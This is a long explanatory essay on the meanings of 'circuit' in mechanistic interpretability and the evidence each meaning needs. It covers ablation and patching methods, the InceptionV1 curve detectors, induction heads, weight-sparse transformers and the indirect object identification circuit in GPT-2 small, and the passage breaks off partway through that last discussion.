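# What "circuit" means in mechanistic interpretability, and what evidence a circuit claim needs

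## Parts of a neural network and ways of intervening on them

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs by examining the numbers inside it as well as its inputs and outputs. Researchers use the field's central term, "circuit", for quite different things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported finding circuits in an image classifier by reading the weights between its neurons. In *CircuitProbe*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported circuits in models that answer questions about video, and a large part of their method was to blank out patches of the video and count how many answers went wrong.

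The word "circuit" is older in neuroscience, where it means a set of connected nerve cells with a particular function. The knee-jerk reflex is one of the smallest examples. The textbook chapter *Spinal Reflexes* describes how stretching the muscle activates a sensory neuron whose fibre makes two connections in the spinal cord. One is to a motor neuron, which makes the stretched muscle contract. The other is to an inhibitory interneuron (a cell that dampens the next one), which acts on the motor neuron of the opposing muscle. Knowing the cells, their connections and whether each connection excites or inhibits is enough to work out why the leg kicks.

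Olah and colleagues described their approach as inspired by neuroscience or cellular biology, and they took the related term "circuit motif", a pattern that recurs across many circuits, from systems biology. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), leading figures in mechanistic interpretability have sometimes called the field the "neuroscience of artificial neural networks". An artificial network is much more convenient to study than a brain, because every connection strength is stored in a file, and a researcher with the file can change one number and run the network again.

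### Neurons, weights and layers

An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice of function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b)$$

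Here the $x$'s are the incoming numbers, the $w$'s are the weights and $b$ is a constant. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 2 on one earlier neuron and −1 on another, and $b$ is zero. If only the first earlier neuron is active, at strength 1, the output is 2. If both are active at strength 1, the output is 1. If only the second is active, the sum is −1 and the ReLU makes it 0. So positive weights excite the neuron and negative weights inhibit it, much as connections in the spinal cord do.

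Neurons are arranged in layers, and in the simplest networks each layer receives the outputs of the layer before it. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares the weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program. By the same analogy, the activations are the values in memory while the program runs.

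Researchers usually draw a network as a graph, with a node for each neuron and an edge (an arrow) wherever one neuron's output feeds into another. They can also choose a different level of detail and let a node stand for a whole layer or for a feature, which is a property of the input that the model represents, such as a curve at a certain angle. Features do not always correspond to single neurons. For example, Olah and colleagues found one neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore often look for a feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a specific weighted combination of many neurons' activations. A subgraph is any selection of a graph's nodes and edges.

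### Inside a transformer

Most current work concerns language models, nearly all of which are transformers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". This example is simple enough to illustrate every technique below.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (A real model might well split "Colosseum" into several pieces, but it is easier to treat it as one, which makes four tokens.) Each token becomes a long list of numbers, its embedding. From then on the model maintains one such list, or vector, for each position in the sentence, and every layer adds something to it. This running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from one layer to the next as

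$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part has added its share. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step.) Follow it back through all the layers and the final vector turns out to be the original embedding plus the sum of everything that every part of the model has written. This is what makes it sensible to talk about the contribution of one part, and to take that contribution away.

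The attention half of a layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and are the only parts that move information between positions. Each head does two jobs that are easy to confuse. First, it determines how much each position draws on itself and on each earlier position. It compares a "query" vector from the reading position with a "key" vector from each of these positions, then converts the results into positive attention weights that add up to one. The table of these weights is the attention map. Second, the head copies information by computing a "value" vector at every position, mixing these vectors according to the attention weights, and adding a transformed version of the mixture to the residual stream at the reading position.

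In the example, a head might have an attention weight of 0.8 from "in" to "Colosseum", with the remaining 0.2 spread over the other tokens. Most of what this head writes at the last position then comes from "Colosseum". But we can't tell from the 0.8 alone whether the head copies the identity of the landmark or, for example, the fact that the word has a capital letter, because that depends on the value weights.

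The other half of the layer is the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the ordinary kind of network described earlier. Its neurons' outputs go back into the residual stream. It handles each position separately, so it cannot fetch information from elsewhere in the sentence. Roughly, attention heads move information between positions and MLPs transform it. Researchers often credit MLPs with recalling facts. For example, an MLP at "Colosseum" might add information about Rome, which a later attention head then copies to "in". Attention heads, MLP layers and single neurons are all components, meaning parts of the model that a researcher can intervene on.

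At the end, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. It then turns the logits into probabilities, and "Rome" gets the highest probability.

### Observing the model

A researcher who wants to know how the model arrived at "Rome" can begin by recording the model's activity without changing it. Attention maps are the easiest place to start. The researcher runs the sentence, prints the attention table for each head, and picks out the heads in which "in" attends strongly to "Colosseum".

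A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains on the model's activations. For example, the researcher could run the model on a few thousand sentences about landmarks, save the residual stream at the landmark's position in some middle layer, and train the probe to predict the landmark's country from it. If the probe then predicts the country correctly for new landmarks, the activations at that point carry information about the country. This result does not show whether the model uses that information.

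The unembedding matrix normally acts only on the last layer's output. The logit lens applies it to the residual stream after an earlier layer, such as layer 5 or layer 15, to show which tokens score highest there. For the Colosseum sentence, the top tokens might be unrelated words in the early layers and "Rome" from some middle layer onwards. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out that this evidence is correlational and that the lens works badly on some models. In BLOOM, for example, the top token in more than half of the earlier layers is often just the input token. This is probably because training fits the unembedding matrix only to the last layer, and earlier layers may encode information differently.

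### Intervening on the model

Ablation removes a component's contribution while the rest of the model runs as usual. Suppose we want to test whether the head with the 0.8 in its attention map matters. Zero ablation replaces its output with zeros. If "Rome" is then no longer the top prediction, the head probably mattered. We can't be sure, because zero is an arbitrary value. The head may never have produced an output like it during training, so the prediction could get worse just because later layers are receiving unfamiliar input.

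Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many sentences. This is less arbitrary, but the average can still be a value that never occurs in practice. Rai and colleagues give the example of a component whose activations all lie on a circle, so that their mean is the circle's centre. Resample ablation avoids this problem by using the head's actual output on another sentence, such as "The Louvre is in", which the model completes with "Paris".

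Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, which means copying an internal activation from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. In our example, the Colosseum sentence is the clean prompt and the Louvre sentence is the corrupted one. In "noising", the researcher runs the clean prompt but replaces the head's output with the one saved from the corrupted run, then checks whether the answer moves away from "Rome". In "denoising", the researcher runs the corrupted prompt with the head's output from the clean run, then checks whether the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". Researchers usually repeat this for every component in the model, one at a time. A finer version, path patching, changes a component's output only as it reaches one particular later component, which tests a single edge in the graph.

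The usual measure of success is the logit difference $D$, the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris". It is better than the score of "Rome" alone, because a component that raises every city name equally cancels out. For denoising, one can then express the result as a fraction recovered:

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If $D$ is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after the patch, the patch has recovered 6/8, or 75 per cent, of the difference. Barez and colleagues note that this figure can fall below 0 or rise above 100 per cent, and that it becomes unstable when $D$ is similar on the two prompts.

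The result also depends on the choice of the second prompt, because patching finds only components that deal with whatever differs between the two prompts. The Louvre prompt is also in English and is also completed by a place, so a component that represents "the answer is a place" does the same thing in both runs, and swapping its output changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" to find where the model represents the language of the prompt. To find what determines which fact the model recalls, they suggest keeping the landmark fixed and patching between a prompt for its city and one for its country.

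Token ablation changes the input instead. The researcher deletes "Colosseum", or replaces its embedding with an uninformative average, and runs the model. Presumably the model no longer answers "Rome", which shows that the answer depended on that word. But all the heads and MLPs are still in place, processing the altered sentence. Zhang and colleagues applied this kind of ablation to video.

### Necessity and sufficiency

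A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it. It is sufficient if restoring it, or leaving only it active, produces the behaviour. Ablation and noising test for necessity, and denoising tests for sufficiency. Neuroscientists use the same distinction. The review *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* contrasts switching a brain region off, to test whether an animal can do without it, with stimulating a region, to test whether this drives the behaviour.

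Noising and denoising can give different results, as a toy case from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. In it, component C produces the right answer only when both A and B supply the right input. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one of them does nothing because the other is still wrong. If C instead needs only one right input, noising only one of them does nothing because the other is enough, while denoising either one restores the answer. A researcher who used only denoising in the first case, or only noising in the second, would find C but miss both A and B.

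The second arrangement occurs in real models. Researchers have found backup heads, which contribute little until an ablation disables another head and then make up for part of the loss. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup supplied about 0.7 of the missing effect, so the ablation revealed only about 0.3 of the original head's contribution. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* discusses a similar case in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that several studies had judged unnecessary for retrieving a memory but that proved sufficient for it.

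Sufficiency also comes in a weak and a strong form. Patching the residual stream at the last position, just before the model's output, from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run fully restores the answer "Rome". The researcher learns almost nothing from this, because that vector already contains the result of all the earlier layers' computation on the clean sentence. Any patch late in the model benefits from earlier computation in this way to some degree. Barez and colleagues set a harder test for a whole circuit, in which the behaviour must survive when everything outside the circuit is given its activations from the corrupted run. For the Colosseum sentence, this would mean holding every head and MLP outside the proposed circuit at its Louvre value and checking that the model still answers "Rome".

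## The first meaning: features and the weights that connect them

The strictest meaning of "circuit" comes from an OpenAI project to reverse engineer an image classifier one neuron and one weight at a time. Olah and colleagues, who introduced the project in 2020, defined a circuit as a "computational subgraph" consisting of "a set of features, and the weighted edges that go between them". Their glossary specifies that each node is a neuron or a direction within one layer. An edge connects two nodes if they are in adjacent layers, and its weight is the one between them in the trained network. If the nodes are directions $n_1$ and $n_2$, and $W$ is the matrix of weights between the two layers, the weight of the edge is $n_1Wn_2^\top$.

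Anyone who claims to have found a circuit in this sense has to explain what each node represents and give the values of the weights that connect the nodes. From these, a reader should be able to work out an algorithm, much as one can with the knee-jerk reflex.

The definition is part of a set of three claims that Olah and colleagues made in the essay about neural networks in general. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of networks and that researchers can rigorously study and understand them. The second is that researchers can also rigorously study and understand the circuits that connect features. The third, "universality", is that analogous features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and compared them to the three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive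 in modern biology, but the other, that cells form rather like crystals, was wrong. The evidence for universality was anecdotal. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in four vision models, but they had not shown that the same pattern of weights produced them in each model.

They valued small circuits because claims about them are falsifiable. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change after an edit to its weights, and a wrong prediction counts against the explanation. For a small enough circuit, they argued, this becomes a matter of mathematical reasoning. They accepted that such claims are narrow, since a true statement about a dozen neurons is little help in predicting what the whole model will do. They hoped that researchers could eventually break statements about the whole model down into statements about circuits.

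### How the curve detector works

Their main example is from InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. One of its early layers, mixed3b (3b for short), contains ten neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same neuron at every position in the image. The connection from one neuron to another is therefore a small grid of weights, one for each relative position, instead of the single weight in an ordinary network. For the curve detectors, the grid is 5 by 5.

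The layer before 3b contains cruder curve detectors, along with line detectors. Olah and colleagues took an early curve detector and a 3b curve detector with the same orientation and plotted the grid of weights between them. The positive weights traced the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. So the later neuron adds up evidence that a smaller piece of curve runs in the right direction at each point along the curve. The early detectors for the opposite orientation had negative weights along the same path.

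A made-up example shows why this works. Suppose five positions on the grid lie along an arch, and at each of them the 3b neuron has a weight of 0.5 on the early "arch" detector and −0.5 on the early "bowl" detector. An arch in the image activates the early arch detector at all five positions, at strength 1, so the 3b neuron's sum is 2.5. A straight line that touches the arch at one point might activate it once, for a sum of 0.5. A bowl that crosses three of the positions gives −1.5, which the ReLU turns into zero. If this account is right, swapping the two sets of weights should turn an arch detector into a bowl detector. In the real weights, the pattern on the grid also rotates with the neuron's preferred orientation.

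The 5-by-5 grid is a simplification. InceptionV1 first squeezes the earlier layer through a narrower one, and the researchers made the grid by multiplying the two sets of weights together, ignoring the ReLU in between. *Visualizing Weights* gives a case where the same shortcut misleads. Some neurons in InceptionV1 detect object boundaries by responding to a change between coarse and fine texture, in either direction. A fine texture can excite such a neuron in one context and inhibit it in another. These two effects cancel in the multiplied weights, so a neuron two layers back can appear to have no influence when it has a lot. Even in the strict sense, reading the weights therefore involves some choice about which weights to read.

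### The evidence that it detects curves

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really are curve detectors, the last three of which rest on circuits:

1. When researchers adjust an image to make one of the neurons fire as strongly as possible, they reliably get curves.
2. The ImageNet photographs that make it fire strongly contain curves at the expected orientation.
3. It responds to artificial drawings of curves near that orientation, and does not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
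4. As researchers rotate a photograph, one curve detector gradually stops firing and the next one starts.
5. (Circuit-based) The incoming weights describe an algorithm for detecting curves, and nothing in them suggests a second cause of firing.
6. (Circuit-based) The later neurons that draw on the curve detectors respond to things that contain curves, such as circles and spirals, and use them in the expected way.
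7. (Circuit-based) When researchers set all the weights by hand according to this algorithm, the resulting neurons behave much like the originals.

The first four arguments are about what the neuron responds to, and would hold even if everyone had misread the weights. Neuroscientists use several of them on biological neurons. The circuit-based arguments explain how the neuron produces those responses.

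The most detailed numbers are also about the neuron's responses. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on a single unit, 3b:379. Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations, as containing a curve, an imperfect curve, an opposing curve or no curve. When the neuron fired strongly, the image almost always contained a curve. But it fired in only 11 per cent of cases, and usually weakly. To judge how much the weak cases matter, the researchers weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs. On that measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the neuron's expected activation. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and found faint curves in many images Cammarata had labelled as having none. Drawn curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the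 average.

This is good evidence that strong firing means a curve, but weaker evidence about what weak firing means, and the 55 per cent figure leaves a fair amount unexplained. The same experiments showed that barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could move the activation by several standard deviations, so the detector is fragile.

The hand-written circuit is the most impressive of the seven arguments, because it tests whether the researchers understood the algorithm well enough to write it down. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that fills in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up to curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares these artificial neurons with the network's natural ones on synthetic curves, and reports that they "approximate the natural ones" across a range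 of radii and orientations. So the algorithm the researchers read from the weights is enough to produce roughly the right behaviour. This does not rule out that the original network also does something else with the weights they left out.

### Dogs, cars and the limits of the method

A larger circuit in InceptionV1 detects dog heads. Over three layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other at each step. It then combines them in neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues found this surprising because the network could have used a cruder method, responding to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement.

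Olah's team also tested the dog-head circuit by editing it. When they removed the neuron for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals facing right. That failure is more specific than we would expect from damaging a random neuron. But the test falls some way short of the original promise of changing a weight and predicting the result, because deleting a whole neuron is a less precise edit.

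A third example shows a problem with the method. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a clean car detector, with positive weights for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They suspected that it lets the network store more features than it has neurons, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. The resulting neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, so its role is unclear.

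The researchers also acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many small weights, even in the curve detectors. *Visualizing Weights* describes the usual practice as looking at the largest weights and stopping when it becomes impractical to continue. It says that no one knows how much of the explanation the remaining weights might contain.

Later work suggests that studying one neuron at a time missed some features. *Curve Detectors* had noted that the 3b neurons leave gaps in the range of orientations, which neurons responding to two different orientations partly fill. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same network. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions chosen from a large set. The autoencoders revealed additional curve detectors that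 no single neuron represents, and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. These results suggest that the original list of nodes was incomplete, but they fit the definition, which always allowed a node to be a direction.

### Query-key and output-value circuits

By 2021 Olah was at Anthropic, where Elhage, Nanda and colleagues tried to do for language models what the earlier project had done for InceptionV1. Their paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), started with very small transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs.

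An attention head computes its queries, keys and values with the weight matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and writes its result with a fourth, $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these matrices always act in pairs. In a one-layer model, one can also multiply in the embedding matrix $W_E$ at the start and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ at the end, which gives two large tables:

$$\text{QK circuit} = W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E \qquad \text{OV circuit} = W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

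Each table has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry in the query-key (QK) circuit tells us how strongly one token attends to another. An entry in the output-value (OV) circuit tells us how much attending to a token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. For a head that helps to complete "The Colosseum is in", the QK entry for "in" and "Colosseum" would be large, and so would the OV entry for "Colosseum" and "Rome". (These equations leave out how the model keeps track of position.)

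This still means reading an algorithm from weights, and it lets us predict odd behaviour. Suppose one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit links "keep" to "in" and "at", and the OV circuit links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but nothing in the head pairs "in" with "mind" rather than "bay". So the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such bugs in the weights of their one-layer models.

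The meaning of "circuit" has already changed, however. In *Zoom In* it meant a set of features in adjacent layers and the weights between them, and a researcher had to establish what each feature was. Here it means a product of matrices inside a single head. The inputs and outputs are tokens, which need no interpretation, and researchers don't have to identify any features in between. The product exists for every head in every transformer, whether or not anyone understands what the head does. A researcher can therefore write down a QK circuit without discovering anything, which was not true of a curve circuit.

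### The induction head on a repeated sequence

The main discovery in the two-layer models was the induction head, which continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. For example, given the meaningless sequence "fox lamp seven fox", a model that continues the pattern should predict "lamp". The induction head depends on another head in the previous layer.

In the first layer, a "previous token" head attends from each position to the one before it and copies across which token was there. The residual stream at each position then contains both the token itself and a record of the token before it:

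| Position | Token | What the first head adds | Matches a query for "fox"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fox | no earlier token to copy | no |
| 2 | lamp | "the token before was fox" | yes |
| 3 | seven | "the token before was lamp" | no |
| 4 | fox | "the token before was seven" | no |

In the second layer, the induction head at position 4 computes its query from the current token, "fox". It computes its keys from what the first head wrote, so the best match is position 2, where the first head wrote that the previous token was "fox". The induction head attends to position 2, and its OV circuit copies the token there, which raises the score of "lamp". If the sequence continues with "lamp", the same steps raise the score of "seven".

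Elhage and colleagues called this K-composition, because the output of one head becomes part of the keys of another. In the weights, it appears as a longer product. If the first head attends only to the previous token, the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ includes the term

$$t_i^\top\, W_E^\top W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} W_E\, t_{j-1}$$

where $t_i$ stands for the token at position $i$, $W_{QK}$ is short for $W_Q^\top W_K$, $W_{OV}$ is short for $W_O W_V$, and the numbers in brackets mark the layer. For the algorithm to work, this term should be large when $t_i$ and $t_{j-1}$ are the same token.

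Elhage and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they gave the model a random sequence of tokens three times over, so that the usual statistics of language were no help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. Second, they looked at the eigenvalues of the matrices. Roughly, a positive eigenvalue in an OV circuit means that some group of tokens raises its own scores, as copying requires, and positive eigenvalues in the QK product mean that tokens match themselves. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both. They cautioned that this is good evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens it should copy.

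They later found a bug in the software that had measured how strongly the heads compose. The corrected figures confirmed the role of the previous-token head, but the simple account was incomplete because two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to several recent tokens.

Olah later used "circuit" more loosely. In a February 2023 comment on the 2021 article, he wrote that Wang and colleagues had described "a complex circuit of attention heads", and noted that they had analysed it only on a narrow range of text. This was the indirect object identification circuit, whose nodes are whole heads. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, defines a circuit in terms of weights and features, then calls it "a fairly fuzzy and poorly defined term". Nanda was one of the lead authors of the 2021 article, so the looser usage did not come only from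 outsiders.

### Why keep the strict meaning?

There is still a good case for reserving the word "circuit" for features and weights. The weights are the same for every input, so an explanation in terms of them lets us predict what the model will do on text nobody has tried, such as a random sequence of tokens or an unusual continuation of "keep". Without some further argument, an experiment that switches components off on a hundred chosen sentences only supports conclusions about sentences like those. The strict meaning also requires researchers to name the features and list the weights, so they can be wrong in many places, and others can find the mistakes by editing a weight or rebuilding the circuit by hand. The field also has other terms for weaker results, such as "important head" for a head that matters for a task.

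I don't think this case is conclusive, even for small models. A weight shows how one feature would affect another if the first were active, but it takes data to find out whether this ever happens. Superposition, in which many features share a limited number of dimensions, makes the problem worse because large weights can connect features that never occur together on real inputs. Such a weight looks like part of an algorithm but has no useful function. So interpreting the weights also requires some evidence about how the model behaves on real text.

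The more common objection is that the method does not scale. Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the curve detectors in a week but spent months on ten neurons, though they also said that the basics of a neuron family are usually clear at a glance. By 2020, Olah's team understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1 quite well, and Olah said that no one understood any non-trivial neural network.

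Language models are harder still. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV circuit has around 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared understanding their one-layer models to understanding a large database, where one can know exactly how it works but can't hold all its contents in one's head. They had also left out MLPs, which contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, because they had made little progress in interpreting MLP neurons. That part of the objection may be weakening, since Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. But a sparse description only means that few neurons are involved, and each could still have several meanings.

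### Training models with few weights

Another response is to train a model whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. When each neuron has so few connections, a concept can't easily be spread over many neurons, and there is no long tail of small weights to account for.

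They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each one, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform the task to a fixed standard. The nodes were small units such as single neurons and single channels within an attention head, and each edge was one nonzero weight. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary dense models that were equally good at predicting code.

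The clearest example is a circuit that closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening quote, copies its type, and predicts the matching quote. The main components have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to this circuit, so Gao and colleagues thought it might be possible to understand the circuit without data from the task.

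Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Understanding this mechanism lets us predict two errors. In a very long nested list, the average gets diluted, so the model should wrongly close the list with one bracket. Unmatched open brackets in an earlier comment should make it wrongly close a flat list with two. Both predictions were correct for the full model, and dilution also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is close to what *Zoom In* had promised, although the researchers changed the input rather than the weights.

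The bracket circuit is much harder to isolate. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out of their account add another 1,217. They said this circuit would probably be difficult to trace without data from the task. They also hand-picked the three tasks they studied because the circuits looked simple, and each one took a researcher about a day.

The main obstacle is computing power. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping the sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models. As an alternative, they trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In one test, when they changed the "quote type" signal in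 the sparse model and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. They call these results preliminary.

Some further evidence suggests that the weights themselves are meaningful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the dense model Pythia-70m.

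To decide which nodes belonged to a circuit, Gao and colleagues mean-ablated all the others and checked that the model could still do the task. They then confirmed that deleting the circuit's own nodes did severe damage. The resulting wiring diagram is a circuit in the 2020 sense, but they used ablation, not just weights, to determine which nodes it includes. They acknowledged that mean ablation is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful to the model. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, replicates their main results and presents evidence that the pruned circuits do not reflect the computations the full model performs.

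## The second meaning: a part of the network that preserves a behaviour

Gao and colleagues used ablation to choose the nodes of a circuit, then read the circuit weight by weight. Much research on language models omits the second step and uses "circuit" to mean a part of the model that preserves a chosen behaviour when researchers ablate the rest.

This usage comes largely from a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety lab. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defined a circuit as a subgraph of the model "responsible for some behavior". The paper noted that this definition was coarser than the 2020 one because its nodes were components instead of features. A whole attention head could be a node, even if it also did unrelated things on other text.

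### Which name comes next?

The model was GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. The task was indirect object identification. For example, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A simple algorithm can solve this task by finding the names, discarding any that occur twice, and outputting the remaining one.

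GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences built from templates. The average logit difference was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They needed a way to separate direct from indirect effects, since a head can raise the score of "Mary" itself or change what some later head does. Ordinary activation patching mixes the two. Their solution was path patching, which tests the connection from one "sender" head to one "receiver":

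1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a corrupted one with three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". Save all the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with every head fixed at its original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the corrupted sentence. The MLPs run as usual.
3. Record what now arrives at the receiver, which could be the final vector or the query of a later head.
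4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

With the final vector as the receiver, three heads caused a large drop. On average these heads gave "Mary" an attention weight of 0.59, so they might have been copying the name. To test this, Wang and colleagues passed the vector for a name through a head's output-value matrix and then the unembedding, and checked whether that name was among the top five tokens. For these three heads it was more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They called these heads name movers. They then made the name movers' queries the receiver, found four heads that influenced them, and worked backwards through the network in the same way.

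The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes ("S" stands for the subject, John):

| Class | Heads | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went" |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went", which also reveals where the first "John" was |
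| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last token, pick up this signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise the score of that name |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly take over if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues went beyond listing the important heads and worked out some of the information that passes between them. The S-inhibition heads could be signalling "avoid the name John" or "avoid the name in that position". To separate these possibilities, the researchers patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. When the name was random but the position was right, the logit difference fell only from 3.55 to 2.45. When the name was right but the position pointed to Mary, it fell to −0.99, so the model now gave "John" a higher logit than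 "Mary". The heads send both signals, but position matters more.

Other parts of the explanation are less complete. Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the induction heads produce a position signal, which is a different function from the one Elhage and colleagues had found. They also didn't have time to check the induction heads' weights, as Elhage and colleagues had done.

The largest gap is the MLPs, which stayed active throughout. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them except the first made the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore need the MLPs to perform the task, and nobody had explained what the MLPs contribute.

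### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit, and later papers have adopted and altered them. All three use $F(C)$, the average logit difference when a circuit $C$ is active and every head outside it is mean-ablated. The means used for ablation come from the three-name sentences, so an ablated head still carries information about the sentence's grammar, but not about which name occurred twice.

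The first test is faithfulness. If $M$ is the full model, it measures the gap

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The gap was 0.46, or 13 per cent of 3.56. In other words, the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the full model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out a lot. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which can produce the answer. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful, though the model uses both. Completeness is meant to catch this. It requires that for every set of heads $K$ in the circuit, the circuit and the model still behave alike after both lose $K$:

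$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ should be small}$$

In the example, if $K$ is the one mechanism in the circuit, removing $K$ from both the circuit and the full model leaves the circuit empty. The full model can still produce the behaviour through its second mechanism, so the gap is large.

The researchers found the backup name movers through a similar experiment. They removed all three name movers, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

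Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps. They then searched for larger gaps by adding heads to $K$ one at a time, each time choosing the head that widened the gap most. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. (The faithfulness result is also 87 per cent, but there a high percentage is good.) The sets that produced these large gaps mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't say what the sets had in common.

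The third test, minimality, asks whether every head $v$ belongs. For each one, there should be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit such that removing $v$ as well makes a noticeable difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ should be large}$$

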